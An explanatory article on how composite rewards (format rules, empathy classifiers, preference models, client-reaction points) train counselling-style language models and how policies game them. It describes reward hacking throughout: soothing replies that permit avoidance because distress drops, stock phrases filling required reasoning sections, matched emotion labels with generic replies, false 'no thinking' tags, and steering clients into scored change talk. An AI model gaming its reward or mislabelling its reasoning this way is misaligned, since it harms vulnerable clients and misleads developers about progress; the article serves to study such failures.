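# Composite reward signals for counselling-style language models, and how models game them

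## What is a counselling-style model, and how does a reward train it?

A counselling model is a language model that replies to people as a counsellor or emotional supporter would. It reads the conversation so far, including the client's latest message, and writes the next reply. The client may be a person in distress or a second language model playing one. Some counselling models conduct a whole session in the style of one school of therapy, while others write one long answer to a long forum post. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) names Ash and Therabot as specialised examples, and cites a randomised controlled trial of Therabot that found significant improvements in symptoms of depression and anxiety.

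To make a counselling-style model, developers usually start with a general-purpose language model and change its behaviour, typically through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example conversations gathered by the developer. At each step, it makes the model more likely to produce the next token (a word or a fragment of one) that the counsellor wrote. Reinforcement learning works on replies that the model writes itself, but it needs something outside the model to give each reply a number, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that imitation trains the model to reproduce a particular text token by token, whereas learning from feedback works on whole replies and also shows the model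 what to avoid.

Imitation and reinforcement learning are often used in sequence. In *Empathy-R1*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Chinese-language model to answer long posts from people seeking help. They first trained it to imitate only 200 examples, each containing a question, a human answer, and a written analysis of the help-seeker's feelings, beliefs and intentions that a psychology professional had checked. The model learned the layout of a counsellor's reasoning, but its replies were somewhat rigid, and the team then used a thousand steps of reinforcement learning to improve them. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and each reply or conversation it produces is called a rollout.

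### One training step

Many recent counselling models are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Suppose a client writes that they know they should stop drinking on weeknights, but that a few glasses are the only thing that gets them through the evening. The model writes several replies, here four, which differ because it picks each word at random according to its own probabilities. A reward function then gives 0.9 to a reply that reflects both halves of what the client said and asks what the evenings are like, 0.5 to each of two replies that offer general sympathy, and 0.1 to one that lists six tips for cutting down.

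A score alone gives little guidance, since 0.5 might be excellent for a hard message and poor for an easy one. GRPO therefore compares each reply with the others in its group. The advantage of reply *i* is its reward minus the group mean:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_G) / G

where G is the number of replies. The mean here is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. The update changes the policy's parameters so that the reply about the evenings becomes more probable and the list of tips less probable. The two sympathetic replies exert no pull in either direction.

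In the basic version, every token in a reply receives the same advantage. If a question raises a reply's score and the reply's advantage is +0.4, any stock phrase in that reply also gets +0.4. This accidental credit should average out over many groups because the phrase also appears in replies with negative advantages, but not if the reward function itself favours the phrase.

Two mechanisms keep the update small. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion based on one batch. A KL divergence penalty grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Yao and colleagues used the model from the end of the imitation stage as their reference. The procedure then repeats with new messages. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, who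 work mainly at the health company Sword Health, drew 16 replies to each of 32 prompts at every step for 200 steps, or roughly 100,000 scored replies in one run. No panel of clinicians could read replies that quickly, so software has to provide the reward.

The original formula also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Yao and colleagues keep this division, but Baldo and colleagues drop it. In the example, it turns ±0.4 into ±1.41. The division matters more when the rewards are nearly equal. With rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48, the highest and lowest get advantages of ±0.02 without the division and ±1.41 with it, so a tiny difference in score affects training as much as a large one. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts with little variation in reward, and adds that in mathematics those can be the hardest and most useful problems, where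 only a few attempts succeed. That defence of the division is arguably weaker for counselling, because a small difference in a learned score may be mostly noise. When all the rewards in a group are identical, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that message. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) attributes this problem to replies that are too similar.

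### Fitting a reward to preferences

One common source of the number is a preference reward model. Annotators see two replies to the same client message and choose the better one. A second language model, altered so that it outputs a single score, then learns to score replies in a way that agrees with those choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

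The function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability. If reply *a* scores 1.5 and reply *b* scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers *a* is 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the model's probability for the actual choice. When *a* scores 1 point more than *b*, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose *a* and 1.31 if the annotator chose *b*. Choices with a lower predicted probability have a higher loss and change the scores more.

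The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 1.5 means only that a reply would probably be preferred to one that scored 0.5, not that it is good. GRPO also uses only comparisons within a group, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that this makes it well suited to such a reward model. The reward model learns from the pairs that annotators saw, but it also scores styles of reply that appeared in none of them, and nobody has checked those scores.

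The choices sometimes come from clinicians and sometimes from a language model. Baldo and colleagues fitted their counselling reward model to preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) used about 34,000 training pairs labelled by GPT-4o and had two psychotherapists check a sample.

### Why counselling has no answer key

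A program can check a model's mathematics by comparing the final answer with a stored one, and its code with a unit test, a short program that runs the code and inspects the result. Counselling has no equivalent check. In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) study motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people resolve mixed feelings about change, and point out that a competent counsellor could answer the same client in several good ways. With the client who drinks on weeknights, a counsellor might reflect the ambivalence, ask about the evenings, or ask whether some information would be welcome. A program that matched replies against one stored answer would score two of these three as wrong. The developer also ultimately wants lasting improvement for the client without harm or loss of autonomy, which can't be read from the text of the reply.

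Writing the standard out in full does not remove the difficulty, because, as Baldo and colleagues observe, written criteria reward only what their writers thought to include. So developers measure what they can. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the therapeutic goal, and a composite reward is a single training score computed from several separately measured components. *Empathy-R1* uses a very simple one. An output earns one point if it contains all the required sections in the right format and another if a learned model places the answer close enough to the question, and the reward is the sum.

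Four families of component recur in this work:

- A rule check is a score that a program computes by a fixed rule, such as the format point just described.
- An empathy classifier is a model trained on human labels to score how much empathy a text expresses.
- A reasoning evaluation scores the analysis that a model writes before its reply, or the fit between the two.
- An expert preference model is a preference reward model that predicts which reply clinicians would choose.

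The boundaries of this category are loose. *DELTA* (2026), for instance, rewards the match between a reply's emotions and the client's, which is close to empathy classification but not quite the same. Yang and colleagues score only reasoning, by adding up rewards for completeness of format, agreement with reference analyses, and logical coherence.

Rewards can also come from an LLM judge or from the client's reaction. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score a reply or a session against written criteria. Huang and colleagues use one to rate whole simulated sessions on a scale that clinical supervisors apply to human therapists. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) uses the client's reaction, rewarding the policy in proportion to any rise in the client's emotional state, up to a maximum of 1.

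One reason developers combine several reward components is to make the reward harder to game. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) does so partly because a model can satisfy a single reward by following its rule while producing clinically meaningless text. With several components, a reply that exploits one may lose points on another. But the combined reward is still a proxy, and how well its components make up for each other's weaknesses depends on how the developer weights and gates them.

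### What counts as proxy gaming

Proxy gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy without serving the therapeutic goal, or while harming it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal treatment in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic outranks one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. A counselling reward that checked only whether a reply names the client's feeling would have the same flaw as the attic-only reward, because a reply that did only this would outrank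 one that asked a good question and noticed a risk but didn't name the feeling.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that when every probabilistic policy is allowed, the only proxies free of such reversals are constant ones and ones that rank policies exactly as the true reward does. Almost every proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, so knowing that a proxy is hackable does little to show whether a particular training run went wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a test for that, defined relative to a starting policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across that policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy.

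By that test, a run in which the score rises but quality stays the same is not hacking. Baldo and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any rise in the score without an improvement in quality. The broader sense suits counselling better because, whether quality falls or stays the same, clients gain nothing and a developer who reads the rising score as progress will be wrong.

A proxy score can rise without the model gaming it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that early in training a high proxy score tends to go with real quality, but that this correlation breaks down when optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of output that the evaluator's training data barely covered. Detecting the breakdown requires a held-out measure, meaning a measure of quality that is not part of the reward.

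The same measure separates gaming from lack of skill. A model that misreads its clients and scores badly is unskilled, and so is one whose proxy score and quality both rise a little and then level off. Gaming shows up as a gap between the proxy score and quality. Gaming also differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains. An overfitted model does well on examples it has seen and worse on new ones, judged by the same standard. A model that games its reward may keep scoring well with new clients because the reward itself is flawed, so testing it on new conversations with the same reward will not reveal the problem.

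Gaming doesn't require intent either. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" for any search process that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward, and the GRPO update is such a process. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly. This can start by chance. The policy happens to sample the token, the reply earns a positive advantage, and the update makes the token more common. Deliberate deception requires more, because the model must represent its evaluator and act to mislead it. Wang and colleagues argue that exploiting surface features can develop into this kind of strategic manipulation as models grow more capable and optimisation intensifies. Evidence of deception would have to come from the model's reasoning, or from a change in its behaviour when it appears to be unobserved. If a counselling model's replies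 only grow longer and more effusive during training, that doesn't show deception.

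## What should the reward stand for, and can it be measured?

To recognise gaming, we first need to define quality in counselling. People usually seek counselling because they want their low mood or worry to ease. They also want to manage daily life, such as getting to work, looking after their children and seeing friends. The counsellor has to keep them safe in a crisis and leave decisions about their lives to them. If counselling works, clients should also learn to get through bad weeks alone, and so need it less.

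These aims become measurable at different times. A safety failure can show in a single reply, such as one that ignores a mention of suicide. Changes in symptoms take longer to measure. The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, asks how often nine symptoms occurred over the past two weeks, so a client who fills it in right after a session is mostly describing life before the session. Better functioning may take weeks to appear, and whether the client relies less on the counsellor may be clear only months after the last session. A reward for one reply covers about a minute and a reward for a whole session about an hour, so neither covers enough time to observe these later changes directly.

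Autonomy poses a different problem, because a client may dislike a counsellor's efforts to protect it. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) includes an excerpt from a fifth session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on thoughts and behaviour. The client has generalised anxiety, calls the therapist the expert, and asks, "aren't you going to tell me what I should do?" The therapist returns to the thought diary they had agreed on, which the client finds silly. Several exchanges later, the client admits fearing what an honest look might bring. A reward based on how pleased the client seemed after the therapist's first answer would probably have favoured a list of instructions.

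### A reply that soothes now and costs later

Suppose a client with social anxiety has to give a presentation at work tomorrow, and writes that they feel sick with dread and are thinking of calling in ill. The policy samples two replies. One tells the client they have been under a lot of strain, there is no shame in staying at home, and looking after themselves comes first. The other says the dread sounds awful, reminds them that it eased after the first few minutes last month, and asks what would make the opening slide manageable.

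Before the reply, the client's distress is 8 out of 10. The soothing reply brings it down to 3 and the other only to 7. If the reward is the fall in distress, the scores are 5 and 1, the group mean is 3, and the advantages are +2 and −2. Training then makes the model more likely to give the client permission to stay at home. An empathy score might well favour the soothing reply too, since it is warm throughout.

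The reply is harmful because the client stays at home, feels better and learns that avoidance works. They never find out whether they could have borne the presentation, so they dread the next one more and ask again for permission to skip it. Measuring distress a week later may not correct the ranking, because the client is calmer in a week without a presentation. The ranking reverses only if somebody checks, months later, how many presentations the client has given and how often they have needed talking out of one. If the developer counts return visits as success, the client's growing dependence will raise the score.

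Reassuring a client that they can stay home for a day might do no harm if they are exhausted and have never missed a presentation before. Whether reassurance is harmful depends on the client's history and what they do next, which a scorer can't assess from a single exchange.

### How well do process measures predict outcome?

Psychotherapy researchers also have to deal with slow outcomes. For decades they have measured process, meaning what happens in the sessions, and tested whether it predicts how clients fare. Several of their process measures are close to reward components. They usually report how well a measure predicts outcomes as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together in an exact straight line.

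*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a moderate correlation between empathy and outcome (*r* = .28). Ratings by clients, observers or therapists of how empathic the therapist seemed predicted outcome better than tests of how accurately the therapist had read the client.

Much of that relation seems to disappear when researchers count empathic reflections instead. These are remarks meant to convey that the therapist has understood the client. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled 43 samples in which raters had recorded whether or how often therapists made such remarks, but not how well. The overall correlation with effectiveness was about .02, and the correlation with outcome after therapy was .03. One transcript in the paper suggests why. A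 therapist guesses why a client feels like a failure, and the client sighs, stays silent for almost nine seconds, and says no. A count treats that reflection the same as one the client welcomes. An empathy classifier that reads only the counsellor's words is arguably closer to the count than to the client's impression.

The therapeutic alliance is the collaborative side of the relationship between client and therapist, and consists of their bond and their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. A 2018 meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues, covering 295 independent samples and more than 30,000 patients, found a correlation of *r* = .278 between alliance and treatment outcome. The correlation was almost the same (.275, across 23 samples) for therapy delivered over the internet, by video or by phone, though human therapists were still involved. It was weaker for dropout (.18) and risk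 behaviour (.17), so a reward based on alliance may not cover safety well. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy*, a 2018 meta-analysis of 53 studies, found that alliance was significantly related to perceived empathy, so a reward that adds the two scores partly counts the same thing twice.

The evidence that a therapist's technical skill predicts outcomes is more disputed. Adherence is how far a therapist uses the methods a treatment prescribes, and competence is how skilfully they use them. *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) reviewed 36 studies and found correlations with outcome of .02 for adherence and .07 for competence, neither significantly different from zero. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues,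 2022) reviewed 62 studies and again found no significant relation for adherence, but competence had a correlation of .17 in conventional analyses.

That increase did not appear in studies whose statistics allowed for some therapists getting better results than others whatever their technique. The competence figure in those studies was .03, but it came from only seven samples with 517 patients, and its confidence interval ran from −.15 to .21, so it does not rule out the .17. Power and colleagues also found correlations of .15 and .23 for treatment integrity, a looser concept that combines adherence and competence, based on four and three samples respectively.

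The average may hide differences between treatments. Power and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis of seven CBT studies by Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues, in which competence correlated at .24 with outcome overall and at .38 for depression. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012), five trained raters scored two sessions per patient on a scale written for that treatment. Competence strongly predicted improvement as judged by other assessors. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (Bergvall, Linde and colleagues, 2024) examined everyday practice instead. It found no support for the idea that raising competence would change results, according to ConsultantLive's *Study Finds No Link Between Therapist CBT Skill and Patient Outcomes*. A developer who rewards scores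 on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which trained raters use to judge CBT skill, is therefore relying on a contested link between competence and outcome.

### What a correlation of .28 buys

Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in outcome that goes with the process measure, which for .28 is 8 per cent. Training works by comparison, though, so another conversion is more telling. Take two clients at random. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the chance that the one with the higher process score also has the better outcome is

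P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. A coin toss gives 50 per cent.

| Process measure | Evidence | r with outcome | Variation shared | Higher score goes with better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist empathy | Elliott and colleagues, 82 samples | .28 | 8% | 59% |
| Alliance | Flückiger and colleagues, 295 samples | .28 | 8% | 59% |
| Competence, conventional analyses | Power and colleagues, 32 samples | .17 | 3% | 55% |
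| Adherence, conventional analyses | Power and colleagues, 37 samples | .06 (not significant) | 0.4% | 52% |
| Competence, allowing for therapist differences | Power and colleagues, 7 samples | .03 (not significant) | 0.1% | 51% |
| Rate of empathic reflections | Elliott and colleagues, 22 samples | .03 (not significant) | 0.1% | 51% |

These percentages probably overstate how useful the reward is. They come from comparing different clients after whole courses of therapy, while GRPO compares alternative replies to the same client, and nobody has shown that the correlation holds there too.

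Training can work even when the reward signal is weak. Suppose a developer samples 16 replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, which on average scores 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the measure correlates at .28 with outcome, and the relation is linear and causal, the expected gain in outcome is .28 × 1.77, or about half a standard deviation. With a correlation of .07, the expected gain is about an eighth of a standard deviation. Over 100,000 scored replies, random errors would largely cancel, and training would still move the policy toward better outcomes.

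But some of the other 92 per cent is systematic. Suppose an empathy score depends partly on whether the reply reflects an accurate understanding of the client's situation and partly on warm wording. Among human therapists the two tend to go together, because a therapist who has listened closely usually sounds as if they have. A policy can make its wording warmer without improving its understanding, and if wording is easier to change, most of the rise in the score will come from wording. The correlation seen among therapists will then no longer hold for the policy.

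The direction of cause matters just as much. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) covers the first seven sessions of 5,350 patients in 17 datasets. Across patients, a better early alliance showed the familiar correlation with fewer symptoms after treatment (*r* = −.27). The study also compared each patient with their own average, which is closer to what a reward needs because the developer wants to know whether a better session helps this client. When a patient rated the alliance one standard deviation above their usual level, their symptoms before the next session were only 0.065 standard deviations lower than usual. In the other direction, a patient who arrived with symptoms one standard deviation worse than usual rated the alliance 0.148 lower afterwards.

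So part of the correlation arises because people who feel better think better of their therapist. Raising the alliance rating in another way, such as through flattery, would not bring that part of the benefit. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first spans about a week and the second about fifty minutes. There is also evidence that the alliance is more than a by-product of improvement. In 66 studies analysed by Flückiger and colleagues, adjusting for factors such as severity at intake and early progress lowered the correlation only from .25 to .22. They add that a direct experiment is not possible, because no one can ethically assign patients to a poor alliance.

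Finally, the studies are of human therapists, most of whom behave within a fairly narrow professional range, so the results give little guidance about a model that reflects feelings in every sentence. Even within that range, the relation between competence and outcome may not be linear. A study of CBT by Branson and colleagues, cited in *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation*, found no linear effect of competence on outcome, although the most competent tenth of therapists had better results and the least competent tenth had worse. If that pattern holds, slightly raising a middling score would not improve outcomes.

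### Trials that measured the clients

Researchers have measured client outcomes directly for a few generative chatbots. The best-known trial is of Therabot, which Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot reduced symptoms more than waiting did in all three groups (*Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, Psychiatric News, 2025).

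Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among Therabot users. This before-and-after figure includes any recovery that would have happened without Therabot. The randomised comparison with a waiting list removes that recovery, but people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so the trial can't separate the effect of the content of Therabot's replies from the effects of attention and expectation. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists the researchers' three explanations: methods drawn from established therapies, unrestricted access, and free-flowing personal dialogue. A reward on the text of replies could improve the first and third, but would not affect access.

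The trial also shows that an average symptom score is a poor measure of safety. According to *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, an article from a company in the field, staff stepped in 15 times over suicidal ideation and 13 times to correct unauthorised medical advice. A trial can show a large mean improvement in symptoms and still include a dangerous reply that the symptom score doesn't record.

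In April 2026, Kuta, Novak and colleagues reported a more demanding comparison in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They assigned 147 adults to a chatbot built for solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone, and asked the two chatbot groups to hold nine conversations over three weeks. On the PHQ-9, the therapy bot beat questionnaires alone by *d* = 0.47, where *d* is the difference between groups in standard deviations, and ChatGPT did so by 0.44. The two bots did not differ significantly on any measure. The team had planned for very large effects, so the trial could have missed a modest advantage for the specialised bot. Still, it provides no evidence that a therapeutic style adds any benefit over a general assistant.

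PHQ-9 scores improved with both bots, but a second depression scale that includes impairment in daily life did not change significantly in either group (*d* = 0.25 and 0.12), nor did well-being (0.12 and 0.20). With groups of 43 to 60 people, this difference between measures may be due to chance. Still, a developer's verdict on the bots would have depended on whether they treated the PHQ-9 or well-being as the whole therapeutic goal.

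ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes another trial reported that month, in which distressed university students had lower anxiety after twelve weeks with a conversational AI platform than after face-to-face group therapy led by people. However, the meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an effect of 0.40 on depression, from ten studies with 1,301 participants, and an effect indistinguishable from zero (0.03) on anxiety, from eight studies with 1,161 participants.

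Some trials treat use of the product as a main outcome. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the company Limbic, tested whether a generative system gets people to engage more with CBT in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. The company article that counts Therabot's interventions reports a 2.4-fold rise in engagement over static digital workbooks. That increase is useful for exercises that people tend to abandon. But engagement would be a risky training reward, because it also rises when a client can't manage without the app, as with the client who keeps asking permission to stay at home.

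### Could the outcome itself be the reward?

None of these trial reports describes using client outcomes as a training reward. For example, Kuta and colleagues' therapy bot got its style from prompts and software design. The counselling rewards described so far, from *Empathy-R1*'s format points to simulated clients' emotional states, also don't include measured outcomes from real clients.

Symptom change is hard to use as a training reward, largely because there are too few scores. The run by Baldo and colleagues needed about 100,000 scored replies, while the Therabot trial had 210 participants, each with a handful of questionnaire scores. A change in symptoms after several weeks is also a single number covering perhaps hundreds of replies, and it doesn't show which of them helped. GRPO adds another problem, because a developer can sample 16 replies to one message but cannot give one client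 16 different courses of counselling from the same starting point.

A developer could instead train a model to predict outcomes from transcripts and use its predictions as the reward. That would tie the reward to client outcomes, but it would be another learned proxy, open to the same failures as the correlations above. Measured outcomes are more practical as a held-out check on a finished model. A trial comparing two versions needs about 390 clients for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.2. A company could run such a trial before a release, but not at each of 200 training steps.

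## What do rule checks reward?

A rule check is fast enough to run on every reply at every training step. It can apply to the text or to a label attached to it. The policy earns points for meeting the literal rule, even if doing so doesn't achieve what the developer intended.

### Longer replies and more questions

Early rules rewarded surface features that tend to accompany good conversation. In *Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation*, Cho, Takahashi and colleagues (2023) wanted to make everyday chat, not counselling, more empathic. They added up four rewards: for differing from dull stock replies such as "I don't know", for expressing surprise, for asking a question, and for length. The length reward was −0.2 for replies under 5 tokens, 0 for 5 to 9, 0.2 for 10 to 14, and 0.5 for 15 or more.

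The models produced more of what the rules rewarded. With GPT-2, average reply length rose from 10.4 tokens with imitation training alone to 14.5 with the rule-based reward. The share of replies containing a question rose from 31 to 56 per cent, and the share with words like "Wow" or "Oh" from 8 to 19 per cent. Ten native speakers who chatted with the models also rated them as more empathic and engaging. But the raters were partly scoring the same features as the reward, because under their instructions a model got the lowest empathy score if its replies were mostly short and could earn a middle score by asking a question.

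The method picks a topic before it writes a reply, and the training also made it pick travel surprisingly often. Cho and colleagues suspect this is because the conversations about travel in their training data are long.

In counselling, the easiest way to satisfy a question rule is to end every reply with a question, whether or not the answer would help. This is an inference, since Cho and colleagues counted questions without judging their purpose. But counselling models probably don't need to ask more questions. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, prompted to do motivational interviewing, made 0.28 reflections per question, while human counsellors made 1.28 in high-quality demonstration sessions and 0.34 in low-quality ones.

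Developers have since moved away from using rules to judge quality. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the lack of an answer key, which led researchers to use evaluators that apply written criteria. Developers still use rules for narrower jobs, mainly checking format.

### Format

Yao and colleagues require their model to write an analysis in four layers before it answers: the client's emotions and context, their causes and beliefs, their intent, and a strategy for the response. A regular expression, which is a text pattern that a program can search for, checks the tags around each layer and around the answer. Written out, their two-point reward is:

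r_total = r_format + r_answer

r_format = 1 if all the tags are in place, otherwise 0

r_answer = 1 if cos(E(q), E(a)) > T, otherwise 0

Here E is a learned model that turns the client's post *q* and the answer *a* each into a list of numbers, cos measures how similar the two lists are, and T is a fixed threshold. Yao and colleagues trained E to place a post close to a professional counsellor's answer and far from generic sentences, answers with mismatched emotions, and other answers in the same training batch.

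*ESCRAG-R1* (2026) adds the same kind of 1-or-0 format point to the score from a preference reward model, and *MOCC-R1* (2026) makes it one of four weighted rewards behind a safety gate. *Psyche-R1* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains on psychology exam questions and gives +1.25 for output that a program can parse and −1 otherwise, plus a score for answer accuracy.

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Kardia-R1*, use a graded version. Their model writes four parts (its understanding of the client, its reasoning, an emotion label and the reply), and the format score is 1 minus the share of format requirements that the output violates. The full reward gives equal weight to three components:

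r = (r_format + r_emotion + r_rubric) / 3

The emotion component checks the label, and the rubric component comes from an LLM judge that scores relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with a persona, and safety.

These designs differ greatly in how much of the reward depends on format. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about what other people believe, gives only 0.1 for format and 1 for a correct answer.

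| Reward | Points for format | Points for the rest | Format's share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | −1 or 1.25 | −1 to 1 | 53% |
| Yao and colleagues | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 50% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 2/3 | 33% |
| *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* | 0 or 0.1 | 0 or 1 | 9% |

Dai and colleagues' rule gives 0.25 to a wrong answer in the right layout but at most 0 to a right answer in a broken layout.

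A format check ensures that software can find each part of the output, so that the client sees only the reply and the other components score the right text. It does not depend on what the parts contain, and Yuan and colleagues say that their format reward doesn't assess whether the content is correct or empathic. The easiest way to pass is therefore to put a stock phrase in each section of the analysis. In Yao and colleagues' design, no other component would penalise this directly, because the answer reward covers only the answer.

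This too is an inference from the rule, and Yao and colleagues don't report it happening. The KL penalty discourages it, because the reference model writes full analyses. A thin analysis might also lead to a worse answer and lose the other point, though the evidence for that is slight. A version trained without the four layers scored 0.296 on BLEU-1, a measure of word overlap with human answers, against 0.314 for the full model. People still liked the full model's replies despite the crude reward. Twenty members of the public ranked replies to 100 posts and put the full model first 44 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for the runner-up, though that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format point.

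Tags can also misdescribe what a model has done. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) discusses general reasoning models that earn more for correct answers given without reasoning. Such a model can produce the tag for "no thinking" and then reason anyway.

*InftyThink+* (2026) argues against a separate format reward. In that system a broken layout stops the task, so the output already loses the task reward, and extra points for format might only encourage template matching. The argument applies to the answer tags in Yao and colleagues' design, because without them there is no answer to score, but not to the four layers, which no later step needs. *SAIL-RL* (2025) deals with empty reasoning by multiplying the reasoning score by the answer score, so a zero for either makes the combined reward zero. But a model has to read the reasoning to score it, so this is more than a rule check.

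### Emotion labels

The emotion component in Yuan and colleagues' reward is 1 if the model's label matches the one stored with the conversation, and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 guarantees only that the two labels agree. Judging from the rule alone, a policy could earn it by writing "anxious" in the label section, if that is the stored label, and then sending the client a reply that would suit anybody.

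The published scores show that a model can match more labels than another and still write replies that are rated less empathic. GPT-4o matched the label only 15 per cent of the time, yet an LLM judge gave its replies 3.29 out of 5 for empathy. ReflectDiffu, a specialised empathy model, matched twice as many labels but scored 1.81 for empathy.

The model also seems to have learned very little from the rule. With Qwen2.5-7B, imitation raised label accuracy from 9.5 to 66.4 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 66.5. The other three base models gained at most 0.6 points from reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that after imitation the model often gives the same label in all eight sampled replies, so they all earn the emotion point or all miss it, and comparing them provides no training signal for the label.

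A matching rule also depends on accurate reference labels. Yang and colleagues check six labels against a reference, one for the counselling strategy and five for the client's belief, desire, intention, emotion and trust, and the reward is the fraction that match. A language model wrote the reference analyses after seeing what the counsellor said. Experts judged 71 to 79 per cent of the mental-state descriptions accurate, depending on the type, so the rule sometimes rewards a mistake. *DELTA* compares whole distributions of emotion instead of single labels, partly to discourage rigid matching.

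### Points for what the client says

In motivational interviewing, change talk is what a client says in favour of changing a habit, and sustain talk is what they say in favour of keeping it or about why change would be hard. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) notes that successful sessions contain more change talk than sustain talk. Galland, Pelachaud and Pecune (2026), in *DREAM*, built a points system on this difference. A small network chooses the counsellor's next move from 13 dialogue acts, such as asking about emotions or giving a solution, and a language model puts the move into words. A second language model plays the client during training, and a classifier labels what the client does.

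| What the client does | Points | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Talks about changing the habit | +5 | Always |
| Talks about keeping the habit | −5 | Always |
| Shares a feeling | +50 | Until the client has done so twice |
| Shares personal information | +100 | Next, until the client has done so twice |
| Voices a realisation | +150 | Next, until the client has done so twice |
| Plans a change | +200 | After all of these |

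The large bonuses are meant to lead the conversation through the phases of motivational interviewing: engaging, focusing, evoking and planning. But they depend only on whether the client produced utterances with the right labels, not on whether the client wanted to share the information or whether it was true or relevant. One piece of personal information at the right moment also offsets twenty statements in favour of the habit.

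A different problem is that a counsellor can avoid the penalty for sustain talk by steering away from the client's doubts. If the client who drinks on weeknights says that a few glasses are the only thing that gets them through the evening, the counsellor loses 5 points, even though that may be the most useful sentence of the session. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) includes guidance that therapists should highlight change talk but not ignore sustain talk, because ignoring it can seem insincere.

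Change talk can also be easy to elicit. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) includes coding instructions that count a client's agreement with change talk offered by the therapist as change talk, and count each separate reason as another instance. Under a reward built on such coding, a counsellor would score higher by reciting reasons to drink less and getting the client to say yes. Nobody has reported a policy doing this.

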